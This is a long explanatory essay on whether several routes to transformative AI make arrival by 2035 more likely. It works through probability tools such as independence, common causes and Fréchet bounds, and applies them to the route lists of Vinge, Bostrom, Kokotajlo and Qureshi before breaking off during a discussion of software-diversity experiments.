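# Do several routes to transformative AI make short timelines more likely?

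## What are transformative AI, a timeline and a route?

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to well past the middle of the century. Some forecasters who expect it within about ten years rely partly on the argument that developers could reach TAI in several different ways and only one has to work, so an early date is more probable than any single way would make it. People in the field often use several of the words in this argument loosely.

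### The endpoint

The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who was then setting priorities for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He thought the comparison with the two revolutions left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a longer definition. On that version any one of these would count:

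- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of the required size;
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in the world of 2016;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, if it drives such a transition itself.

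In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who encountered the definition underestimated how large a change it requires, probably because people usually use "fourth industrial revolution" to mean something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than any produced by the Black Death, the world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

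Even so, the definition leaves borderline cases unclear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions then in use and found all four somewhat ambiguous, since nobody had settled what counts as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power. Qureshi (2025), in *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates TAI from when a system capable of transforming society first appears in a laboratory. Deployment and diffusion come later and could take years. The dates below use the same convention.

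Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, whereas TAI refers to effects on the world, according to LessWrong's *Transformative AI*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Karnofsky meant TAI to be the more inclusive term. An AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to count as TAI while remaining poor at much else that people do. Under looser definitions, AGI can also exist without TAI. In a small Cybernews survey of October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of 103 researchers thought AGI already existed, though there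 has been no new industrial revolution so far.

Full automation of work is another endpoint, and forecasts put it decades later than AI that can do every task. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about both. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. Machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to fill every occupation, so one would expect similar answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 round, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation, 69 years later. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek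 lázadói félnek* (2026), the years were 2042 and 2098 in the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, and the researchers who ran the survey could not say why the gap is so wide.

Sarma and colleagues take full automation to require economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but it doesn't fit the question, which was about machines that people could build, whether or not firms would buy them. Perhaps many respondents still took "automation" to mean something that happens in workplaces.

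Forecasts for different endpoints cannot be meaningfully averaged. The midpoint of 2042 and 2098 is 2070, which is not a forecast for either endpoint. Readers can instead order the endpoints by strictness. Karnofsky judged that a system meeting the stricter definitions would likely, though not definitely, count as transformative too, so the probability of machines that outperform people at every task is a rough lower bound on the probability of TAI by the same date.

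### Timelines

People quote timelines as single years, but a timeline is a probability distribution over dates. Picture a graph with calendar years along the bottom and, above each year, the probability that TAI has arrived by then. Statisticians call the resulting curve a cumulative distribution function:

F(t) = P(TAI arrives by the end of year t)

The curve never falls. Suppose a forecaster's curve passes through 15% at 2030, 40% at 2035, 50% at 2040 and 70% at 2060. She would answer "40% by 2035" if asked about 2035, and "2040" if asked for her median, the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The first answer sounds as if she takes early arrival very seriously and the second as if she expects to wait, but both come from the same curve.

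Forecasters with the same median can still disagree about the rest of the curve. A colleague whose median is also 2040 might give only 10% to arrival by 2035, because he puts nearly all his probability between 2036 and 2045. The two forecasts of arrival by 2035 then differ by a factor of four.

Surveys collect both kinds of answer. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half the participants named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave the probability of its existing in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 responses and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement, so the published curve partly reflects the analysts' choices. That curve gives a 10% chance by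 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a writer can accurately cite it for either an early date or a much later one.

A curve need not reach 100%, since TAI may never come. A forecaster who assumes that TAI will arrive some day will therefore give an earlier median year than she would without that assumption.

A "short" timeline here means TAI by 2035, so its probability is the height of the curve at 2035. Qureshi chose that year when it was ten years away, and it is now nine years away. A forecaster who said 40% in 2025 and still says 40% now in effect expects slightly faster progress than before, because a year has passed without TAI.

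### Routes, scenarios and forecasting methods

A route is a mechanism that could produce TAI. One is compute scaling, in which developers train systems broadly like today's with more and more computing power until the systems become capable enough. Another is recursive improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next and, in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), "decades of progress could happen in years". Several routes can operate at once and reinforce each other.

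A scenario is a complete story of how events go. Qureshi builds five scenarios from a tree of questions, such as whether scaling runs into a serious bottleneck and whether AI systems begin to automate AI research. In one scenario, scaling keeps working. In another, it stalls and automated research keeps progress going, and in yet another, both happen together. Because the same couple of mechanisms recur across the scenarios, they don't count as five separate routes.

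Scenarios on different branches of one tree exclude each other, because only one branch can happen. Their probabilities therefore add up, so five scenarios at 8% each have a combined probability of 40%. Routes, however, can overlap. If two routes each have a 30% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 30%, if they always succeed together, to 60%, if they never do.

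Some scenarios do not include TAI. Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity*, the research programme behind Qureshi's report, describes scenario planning as exploring possible futures and then testing strategies against them. Planners therefore have good reason to include futures in which progress disappoints. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios written for policymakers, includes some in which capabilities plateau. The number of published scenarios thus does not show how many ways TAI could arrive.

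A forecasting method is a way to estimate when TAI will arrive, not a way to build it. Expert surveys, prediction markets and trend extrapolation are all forecasting methods. The word "compute" is the most likely source of confusion because it is used for both a route and a method. Compute scaling is a route that developers pursue with chips and electricity, while a compute-centric model is a method for projecting how much computing power developers will have and when that might be enough for TAI.

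If five routes each have a 20% chance of producing TAI by 2035, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That leaves a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. But if five forecasting methods each put the probability of TAI by 2035 at 20%, the combined estimate is still about 20%, because they all estimate the same quantity. Their agreement may give a forecaster more confidence in that figure, but the five estimates don't add up to a higher probability.

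### Two flights and a storm

The 67% rested on the assumption that the routes' fortunes are unconnected. An example from ordinary life shows how much hangs on it.

A traveller holds tickets for two flights home tonight from the same airport. There is a 20% chance of a storm that grounds everything. If no storm comes, each flight has a 90% chance of leaving, and a problem with one, such as a missing crew or a faulty door, doesn't affect the other. Each flight therefore leaves with probability 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. This is its marginal probability, meaning its chance of leaving when the traveller knows nothing about the other flight.

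If she treats the flights as independent, she calculates that both fail with probability 0.28 × 0.28, about 8%, which gives her a 92% chance of getting home. That estimate is too high because no flight leaves on a stormy night. On a calm night at least one leaves with probability 99%, so her real chance is 0.8 × 0.99, or 79%. The extra ticket raises her chance by 7 percentage points, not the 20 she expected.

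What misled her was a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. To find the chance that the later flight leaves given that the airline has cancelled the earlier one, divide the probability of both events together by the probability of the cancellation:

P(later leaves | earlier cancelled) = (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.28 ≈ 26%

So a cancellation lowers the later flight's chances from 72% to 26% because it is evidence of a storm, even though neither aircraft affects the other. Two events are independent when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so these flights are not independent.

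Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends. Treating those 18 as independent would imply at least an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The researchers warn against this in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), because the categories overlap and the underlying scenarios may interact. The same objection applies to treating the routes on a list of routes to transformative AI as independent.

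### The argument, premise by premise

With the terms in place, the argument from several routes looks like this:

1. Several routes to TAI exist.
2. Each of them has a real chance of producing TAI by 2035.
3. One success is enough.
4. The routes do not all fail together.
5. So TAI by 2035 is more likely than any single route suggests.

The broad definition of transformative AI makes premise 1 easier to support, because more routes can lead to something that meets it. Karnofsky wanted a term that allowed for many possible paths, including ones that copy few of the human brain's functions.

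Premise 2 needs a probability for each route, because a list of conceivable routes is weak support on its own. If five independent routes each have a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 5%.

Premise 3 is trivially true if each route could lead to TAI without the others. But automated AI research can't begin until AI systems are good enough to do the research. In her chapter on recursive improvement, Qureshi assumes for the sake of argument that the field will eventually reach that threshold. If only further scaling can get it there by 2035, then scaling and recursive improvement are two stages of a single route, and both have to succeed.

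Premise 4 is the most disputed, and it can be read weakly or strongly. The weak reading requires only some chance that another route succeeds when the most promising one fails. That is hard to deny, and it is enough to make the conclusion true, but the gain could be a single percentage point. Raising the probability from 20% to something like 67% requires the routes to fail for largely separate reasons, which is a much bolder claim. The objections that Qureshi collects against her two main routes overlap. Sceptics of compute scaling point to the supply of chips, electricity and investment, and to governments that might restrict access to computing power. Sceptics of recursive improvement also cite growing demands for compute and energy, so a shortage of either could block both routes.

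## Who has argued from the number of routes, and what did they claim?

Since 1993, at least four writers have published arguments based on a list of routes to TAI, but they reached different conclusions. Only the most recent, Qureshi, treated the number of routes as a reason to expect TAI by a particular year.

### Four means and a hardware trend

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than human ones. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and the essay began as a talk at a NASA symposium. He listed four means:

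- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman mind;
- interfaces so intimate that a person using one counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge wrote, in a parenthesis, that science might succeed by several means and that this was "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". He didn't say that it was a reason to expect the event soon.

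Vinge based his date on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. From that trend he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

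Vinge also noted that every route on his list except biology depends on hardware, and he described how computers, networks and interfaces could all fail at once. At a 1992 workshop, most participants guessed that machines would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that a single neuron might do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines of the day could be ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge thought, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the event might never come.

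By 2023 none of the four means had produced a superhuman intellect, but some had got much further than others, and computers had got furthest. Language models could hold a conversation, write working code and pass professional exams, though they still failed at things most people find easy. They have improved a lot since, but most of the researchers in this month's Cybernews survey did not think even AGI, a lower bar than Vinge's, had arrived.

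In 1993 he saw the quickest progress in the internet, which has since grown to billions of users without becoming an intelligent entity. But it supplied much of the text on which developers trained their language models, so one of his routes contributed to another.

Vinge had asked for interfaces that let people reach a computer without being tied to one spot, and the smartphone provided that. Direct links to the brain are still medical devices. Grace (2014), in *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group, wrote that such links could relieve Parkinson's disease and let paralysed patients communicate and control robot arms. Implants have improved since, but they still don't make healthy people cleverer.

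The biological route has progressed most slowly. In the genetic studies that Grace collected, genes could predict only 1% or 2% of the variation in intelligence between people. Prediction has improved, but nobody has used it to raise human intellect beyond its natural range.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence, through networks and interfaces, was very likely much easier than building AI from scratch. So far, building AI has proved easier. This is a reason to list several routes, since a forecaster who watched only the one Vinge favoured would have missed the progress in AI. His outer limit of 2030 is still four years away.

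### Five paths that get there eventually

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant by the title any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The second chapter goes through five paths to it:

- artificial intelligence;
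- whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer;
- biological enhancement, chiefly by selecting embryos;
- brain–computer interfaces;
- better networks and organisations.

He opened the chapter by saying that having several paths makes it more likely that at least one will reach the destination. In the summary he wrote that the many paths "should increase our confidence that we will eventually get there", because progress can continue on another path if one is blocked.

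The word "eventually" is easily lost in paraphrase. Grace keeps it in her notes on the end of the chapter, but in her notes on the chapter's opening, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, she writes only that several paths make it more likely "we will get there somehow", which a hasty reader could take as a claim about timing. Neither passage in the book mentions a year.

When Bostrom did discuss dates, he thought experts had put too little probability on late ones. He reported expert surveys whose combined medians gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought a 10% chance of still having no such machine in 2075, or even in 2100, was too low. In an article for The Conversation, he complained that some reviewers of the book believed he had strong opinions about when it would happen. He wrote that he had none, because several paths should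 get there eventually, nobody knew which would get there first, and it could happen much sooner or very much later than the experts' median estimate.

His remarks on each path also show why the list gives little support for an early date. For embryo selection, he allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic information, another ten for enough parents to start using the technique, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to grow up and start work. The total is 35 to 45 years, which gives a date of roughly 2050 to 2060 counting from the book's publication.

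Emulation needs three technologies: microscopes that can scan a whole brain in enough detail, software that turns the scans into a model, and hardware to run it. Grace summarised his estimate for emulation as very roughly mid-century. He expected that networks and organisations would mostly help people solve problems faster, which would speed up work on the other paths.

Bostrom thought brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to work, for a reason quoted in the discussion under *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. People already take in information through their eyes faster than they can make sense of it, so an implant that only added more would achieve little. Engineers would also have to upgrade the parts of the brain that do the thinking, which make up nearly all of it. Anyone able to do that could build an AI without the surgery.

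A forecaster in 2014 looking twenty years ahead would have found one serious candidate among the five routes listed. Biological enhancement wouldn't count as a route to TAI anyway, because it produces cleverer people rather than AI.

The paths are also connected. Bostrom thought this strengthened his conclusion, because cleverer scientists would make faster progress on AI, and a partly successful attempt at emulation might teach engineers enough to build a brain-like AI. A reader in the *SRG 4* discussion drew the opposite conclusion, writing that "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." The reader argued that enhanced people and better organisations would soon hit limits, so only digital minds had a realistic chance of going far beyond what exists now. Someone answered that a team of people with ever better AI had no upper limit, and the reader replied that most of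 the superintelligence would then be coming from the AI.

The objector seems right about the short run, since scientists born from selected embryos can't help anyone build AI by 2035. Over a century the objection is weaker, because embryo selection doesn't require any insight into how to build AI, and a society stuck on AI could still become smarter and try again.

A smaller problem is that Bostrom did not always count the same five paths. In his article for The Conversation, he listed brain-inspired AI, AI worked out from mathematical principles, and AI found by brute computational search as three separate paths, along with emulation and biological enhancement. In the book, he had counted all three kinds of AI as one path.

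### A trillion times more computing power

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who was researching timelines, imagined a world where every computer suddenly became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so 12 OOMs is a trillionfold increase.) Researchers in this world have the same ideas they had in ours up to 2020. Kokotajlo asked a narrower question, which was how likely these researchers would be to build TAI by the end of 2020.

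Forecasters count training compute in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23. A project of the same standing in the imagined world could spend 10^35. Kokotajlo sketched five ways to use the budget:

- **OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game *StarCraft*, enlarged ten million times to about the size of a human brain. Its developers train it on some 30,000 video games and then on predicting text, images and video.
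- **Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model trained on the world's text, audio and video. Its developers chain thousands of calls to the model into a kind of bureaucracy, in which some calls break a task into parts and others do the parts. They then breed the bureaucracies, keeping the best of 50,000 in each generation.
- **Crystal Nights**, named after a short story, reruns evolution in a virtual world. An estimate that Kokotajlo cited put the cost at 10^41 FLOP, a million times over budget, so the designers would need shortcuts such as starting with large-brained animals and breeding directly for intelligence.
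- **Skunkworks** is automated engineering. Software generates designs, tests them in detailed simulations and improves the winners. NASA had already flown antennas designed like this, and a pair of them reached 93% efficiency where a conventional pair managed 38%.
- **Neuromorph** simulates a brain from an imperfect scan, fills the gaps with plausible guesses and selects the versions that learn. The budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, each running for a simulated year.

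He thought each of the five would probably produce something transformative within five years. His answer to the question was 90%, and he said it would have been 99% without allowing for unknown problems and for people who disagreed with him. He could not describe a reasonably plausible world in which all five failed and so did whatever else researchers thought of. He also called the 99% obviously overconfident.

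If the five programmes were independent, each would need only about a 60% chance of success to give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance that all five fail would be 0.4^5, or about 1%.

But none of the five could go ahead as described without the fairy's gift of compute. Amp(GPT-7), Crystal Nights and Neuromorph would each use all 10^35 FLOP, OmegaStar would need at least a tenth of it for the video games alone, and Skunkworks depends on simulations that use a million times more compute than engineers' existing ones. One commenter calculated that even a computer working near the physical limit of energy efficiency would need nearly three times the world's 2022 electricity output to perform 10^35 FLOP.

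Kokotajlo assumed that developers had plenty of computing power so that he could ask only whether existing ideas would then be enough. His 90% is conditional on that assumption, and it would be a mistake only if someone quoted it as a forecast for a world without that much computing power.

To derive a date from it, he used a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with current knowledge, and then projected falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. By Kokotajlo's reading, she gave about a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. If someone instead thinks the chance is 80%, scaling up that part of her curve in proportion multiplies every earlier probability by 80/50, or 1.6. The 30% that Cotra's curve gave for a little after 2040 becomes 48%, and the median moves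 from about 2050 to the early 2040s.

That calculation depends mostly on Cotra's projections, and the five programmes provide no evidence about those. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the comments, arguing that if computing power grew only at its older pace of about two orders of magnitude a decade, a large increase would be many decades away. Kokotajlo answered that spending would also rise once developers believed they were close. He may have been right, but that argument is separate from the one based on the five programmes.

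Other commenters accepted the extra compute but questioned the programmes. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why, as far as he knew, nobody had yet used Neuromorph to produce anything as impressive as a worm. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and he calculated that simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder per neuron, since a worm's genes could specify each of its neurons separately and human genes can't. Shah pointed out that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the simulation would cost $300. Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the weakest of the five programmes, though he still gave it better than even odds.

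An engineer from the aerospace industry doubted Skunkworks because simulations in that field often lack good experimental data, such as data on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, and more computing power wouldn't provide it. Kokotajlo largely agreed. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, couldn't see how an AI that was superb at playing games or predicting text would transform an economy.

An argument from several routes can survive an objection to one of the five programmes, because the other four remain. An objection that applies to several programmes at once weakens the argument more, and Kokotajlo raised one himself in a later comment. Language models had been improving predictably as they grew, but he put perhaps a 20% chance on that pattern breaking within the next six orders of magnitude. If it did, Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar would probably both fail.

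Shah had a broader worry that matching the brain with present methods might take more compute than even a trillionfold increase would provide, because evolution needed a lot of computation to produce the brain and engineers seldom design things much better than evolution does. If so, all five routes could fall short for the same reason. Kokotajlo had been able to imagine only one kind of failure, which was close to this one. It was that some mental structure might be so hard to find that even Crystal Nights would miss it, and Kokotajlo had set it aside as implausible.

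Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on how much computing the brain does, considered the same question and gave a probability of 65%. He therefore put the chance that all of the programmes would fail at 35%, compared with Kokotajlo's 10%. Kokotajlo didn't think 65% was unreasonable, but said that when he put a figure in line with Carlsmith's views into a later model of AI progress, the model still gave a 50% chance of runaway progress by 2033. That date again came from a model of how fast computing and research would grow.

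### Seven scenarios for 2035

In *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, Qureshi added a deadline to the argument by choosing 2035 in advance and looking for ways to reach TAI before then.

The case for compute scaling, as she sets it out, depends on two claims, and a sceptic can deny either. The first is that compute will remain the main thing that improves AI systems. The second is that the supply of compute will grow fast enough for somebody to carry out a large enough training run by 2035.

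She divides recursive improvement into two kinds. Direct recursive improvement is the automation of AI research, with many copies of each generation of systems helping to build the next. Whether this produces TAI by 2035 depends on when it starts, how fast it goes, how long it lasts and how much more progress TAI requires. Indirect recursive improvement works through the rest of society. AI products earn money that companies spend on more chips, better tools speed up science, and rivalry keeps governments and firms investing.

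Her scenario tree also branches on whether the indirect loops are strong enough to overcome a stall and on how strong direct improvement is, in addition to the questions about bottlenecks and automated research. Five of the branches end in TAI by 2035.

| Scenario | Does scaling stall? | What carries progress to TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | Scaling is enough |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Indirect loops, such as reinvested revenue, get progress moving again |
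| New Spark | Yes | Direct improvement keeps up the current pace, and TAI is already near |
| New Engine | Yes | Direct improvement speeds progress up, so TAI can start far away |
| Dual Engine | No | Scaling and direct improvement work together |

In two further scenarios outside the tree, developers adopt a new approach to AI that reaches TAI fairly quickly without relying much on either mechanism.

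Qureshi argues that having seven routes to transformative AI "should strengthen our overall degree of belief in short timelines". She doesn't say by how much, and she doesn't single out any of the routes as especially likely.

In some of her scenarios, one mechanism really does back up another. If developers run out of good training data, for example, AI researchers might find methods that need less of it, and the second mechanism would then keep progress going when the first stalled. She makes a similar case for run-time compute, which means letting a finished system think for longer instead of training a bigger one. She counts it as a second way to scale that strengthens the overall case, but notes in a footnote that it doesn't help if physical computing power is what's scarce.

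New Spark and New Engine depend on narrower conditions than the table suggests. Both assume that the indirect loops are too weak to restart stalled progress. Yet Qureshi also holds that direct improvement would probably level off without those loops to supply money, tools and motivation. Both scenarios are possible, but they require loops that are too weak to end the stall by themselves and still strong enough to keep a large number of automated researchers running.

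A reader of her summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the general difficulty that, without numbers, "we are left with many things being 'plausible'", and it was hard to say whether seven "plausible"s add up to a "likely".

Qureshi essentially agreed. She had planned an appendix with a basic model, but left it out because her first attempt was "wildly sensitive to small changes" in every parameter and didn't feel useful. She invited others to try. She added that the report was more valuable as a guide to the debate than as proof that short timelines are likely.

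Her trouble with the model is easy to reproduce. Suppose direct improvement has to meet four conditions, one for each of her questions about it: it must start soon enough, go fast enough, last long enough and have a short enough distance to cover. If each has a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the scenario's probability is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 70% chance, it is 24%. Few people could confidently choose between those inputs, yet the choice changes the answer roughly fourfold.

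### What each list supports

| Author | Routes listed | What their number is supposed to support | Date, and where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Four means to superhuman intelligence | That it will happen | 2005 to 2030, from the hardware trend |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Five paths to superintelligence | That it will happen eventually | None |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Five research programmes | That 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the ideas of 2020 | 2020 in the imagined world; in ours, whatever a separate forecast of computing power gives |
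| Qureshi, 2025 | Seven scenarios | That TAI by 2035 is more credible | 2035, fixed in advance |

Bostrom's conclusion is the easiest to defend, because a path that takes forty years still counts and only a permanent obstacle can block it. Kokotajlo's doesn't depend on how fast computing power grows, since he assumes as much of it as he needs. Qureshi's has neither advantage, so a chip shortage that ended in 2036 could rule out most of her scenarios at once without affecting Bostrom's claim.

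## How much can a further route raise the probability?

Qureshi did not say how much several routes should strengthen a belief in short timelines. The size of the gain depends on how often the routes fail together. Five routes with a 20% chance each can give a total of 20%, 39%, 67% or even 100%. (The 20% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real route.)

### Independent routes

It is easiest to start with failure, because at least one route can succeed in many combinations, while "none succeeds" is a single case. If a route has probability p of producing TAI by the deadline, it fails with probability 1 − p. For independent routes, the probabilities of failure multiply, so n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one succeeds:

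P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Five routes with a 20% chance each give a combined probability of 1 − 0.8^5, the same 67% as before. If the routes have different probabilities, the combined probability is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure.

If five routes each have an independent 20% chance of success, each adds less to the total probability than the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the earlier ones fail. The first adds 20 percentage points. The second succeeds in 20% of the remaining 80%, which adds 16 points, and the fifth adds about 8. A sixth route with only a 2% chance would add less than one point.

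### With nothing known about dependence

Suppose a forecaster trusts the five figures of 20% but has no idea how the routes' fortunes are connected. All she can then say is that the total lies between 20% and 100%. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, which George Boole anticipated in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet derived explicitly in 1935:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ sum of the probabilities, capped at 100%

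Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, draws such events as layers over a line of length 1. The line could be a strip of wood 100 cm long, on which every point stands for one way the future could go. Each of five routes is then a 20 cm ribbon covering the futures in which that route succeeds. If all five ribbons lie on top of each other, they cover only 20 cm, because the routes always succeed together and four of them add nothing. If the ribbons lie end to end, they cover the whole strip, and exactly one route succeeds in every future. No arrangement can cover less than the longest ribbon or more than the ribbons' combined length. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*, point out that neither limit can be tightened without further information, since events can be constructed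 that reach each one.

Neither extreme plausibly describes real routes. The lower one would require all five research programmes to succeed or fail together, and the upper one would require that any one of them be certain to succeed if the other four failed.

An identity in the same survey shows what happens in between. The sum of the routes' probabilities equals the average number of routes that succeed, if the average includes the futures in which none does. It follows that

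P(at least one succeeds) = sum of the probabilities / average number of successes when there are any

Five routes that each have a 20% chance of success produce one success on average, however they depend on each other. The probability that at least one succeeds is 20% if all five always succeed or fail together, and 100% if exactly one always succeeds. If the routes are independent, an average of about 1.5 succeed in the futures where any do, so the probability is 1/1.5, or 67%. The usual kind of dependence makes routes tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the probability below 67%.

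A forecaster can narrow the range if she can also estimate how often two routes succeed together. Suppose that whenever one route succeeds, each of the others has a 50% chance, so any given pair succeeds together with probability 10%. The bounds that Yang and colleagues review then put the probability that at least one route succeeds between 33% and 60%. If every pair is independent, a given pair succeeds together with probability 4%, and the range is 60% to 84%. Pairwise independence doesn't guarantee the 67%, because routes that are independent in pairs can still be dependent as a group. Adler, Karp and Ross (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union*, derive tighter bounds from the probabilities of larger combinations. But few people have any idea how often three particular routes to TAI would succeed together, so it is usually easier to ask what the routes have in common.

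### A condition that every route needs

Suppose all five routes need the same thing, such as enough electricity for very large training runs. The condition holds with probability 0.4. If it holds, each route succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and if it doesn't, none of them succeeds. Each route still has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance, as before, but together they give

0.4 × (1 − 0.5^5) = 0.4 × 0.97 ≈ 39%

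Ten such routes would give 39.96%, and no number of them can pass 40%. In general, a condition that every route needs caps the total:

P(at least one succeeds) ≤ P(the condition holds)

This is because a route can succeed only in futures where the condition holds. The traveller with two plane tickets needed a night without a storm, so no number of extra tickets could have raised her chance of getting home above 80%.

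A further route raises the probability much more if it doesn't need the condition. Suppose four routes that need the electricity together have a 37.5% chance of success. A fifth route of the same kind, with a 20% chance on its own, adds 1.25 points. A fifth route that also has a 20% chance, but doesn't need the electricity and is independent of the other four, raises the total to 1 − 0.625 × 0.8 = 50%. That is a gain of 12.5 points, ten times as much.

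The cap is strict only if the condition is necessary. If there is a 5% chance that some route succeeds even when the condition fails, the limit rises to 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 43%. A forecaster who is nearly sure that a condition is necessary can still use its probability as an approximate cap, as long as she adds a little for the chance that she is wrong.

The cap can be very low when every route must meet several requirements. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) divided progress toward "transformative AGI" into ten steps, covering software, hardware and social or political disruption. They estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had succeeded, then multiplied the ten estimates and got 0.4%. Their endpoint is stricter than TAI, since it requires AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. But if every route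 to that endpoint must pass through all ten steps, and the ten estimates are right, listing more routes cannot raise the 0.4%. Getting a higher figure would require disputing the estimates or finding a route that skips a step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the steps in general terms, without assuming a particular algorithm, to make such a route hard to find.

This is a conjunctive argument, whereas the argument from several routes is disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both as simplifications, because real outcomes usually depend on a mixture of "and" and "or". The electricity example has both, since TAI arrives if there is enough electricity and at least one route works.

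### Shared difficulty

Routes can also fail together without sharing a strict requirement. Suppose TAI is either fairly easy or very hard to build, with equal probability. In the easy case each of five routes has a 35% chance of success by the deadline, and in the hard case 5%, so the average is again 20%. The total is

½ × (1 − 0.65^5) + ½ × (1 − 0.95^5) ≈ 56%

That is 12 percentage points less than for independent routes, although no team affects any other and no single obstacle can stop them all. Uncertainty about how hard the problem is lowers the combined probability, just as a connection between the routes would. It doesn't cap that probability, however, because each route has some chance even in the hard case. Twenty such routes would give 82%.

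Engineers met the same problem when they duplicated parts to make systems safer. They call several failures with one shared cause a "common cause failure". In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that these failures can undo the benefit of spares. The nuclear industry led the work on them, with guidance dating from 1975.

Software provides better measurements because researchers can run thousands of programs on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. Engineers once hoped that separate teams writing programs for the same task would make independent mistakes. Experiments in the 1980s showed that they generally didn't, and the usual explanation is that different programmers find the same cases difficult.

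Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, repeated the exercise with thousands of human-written programs and thousands more from 14 language models. They paired programs and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input, much as a list of routes fails only when every route does. One task was to find the longest run of steps that a simple arithmetic rule produces from a range of starting numbers. On this task, pairing human-written programs that failed on an average of one input in 10,000 reduced failures about 168-fold. If the failures had been independent, the reduction would have been 10,000-fold. Pairing a human-written program with one from a language model reduced failures about 6,300-fold.

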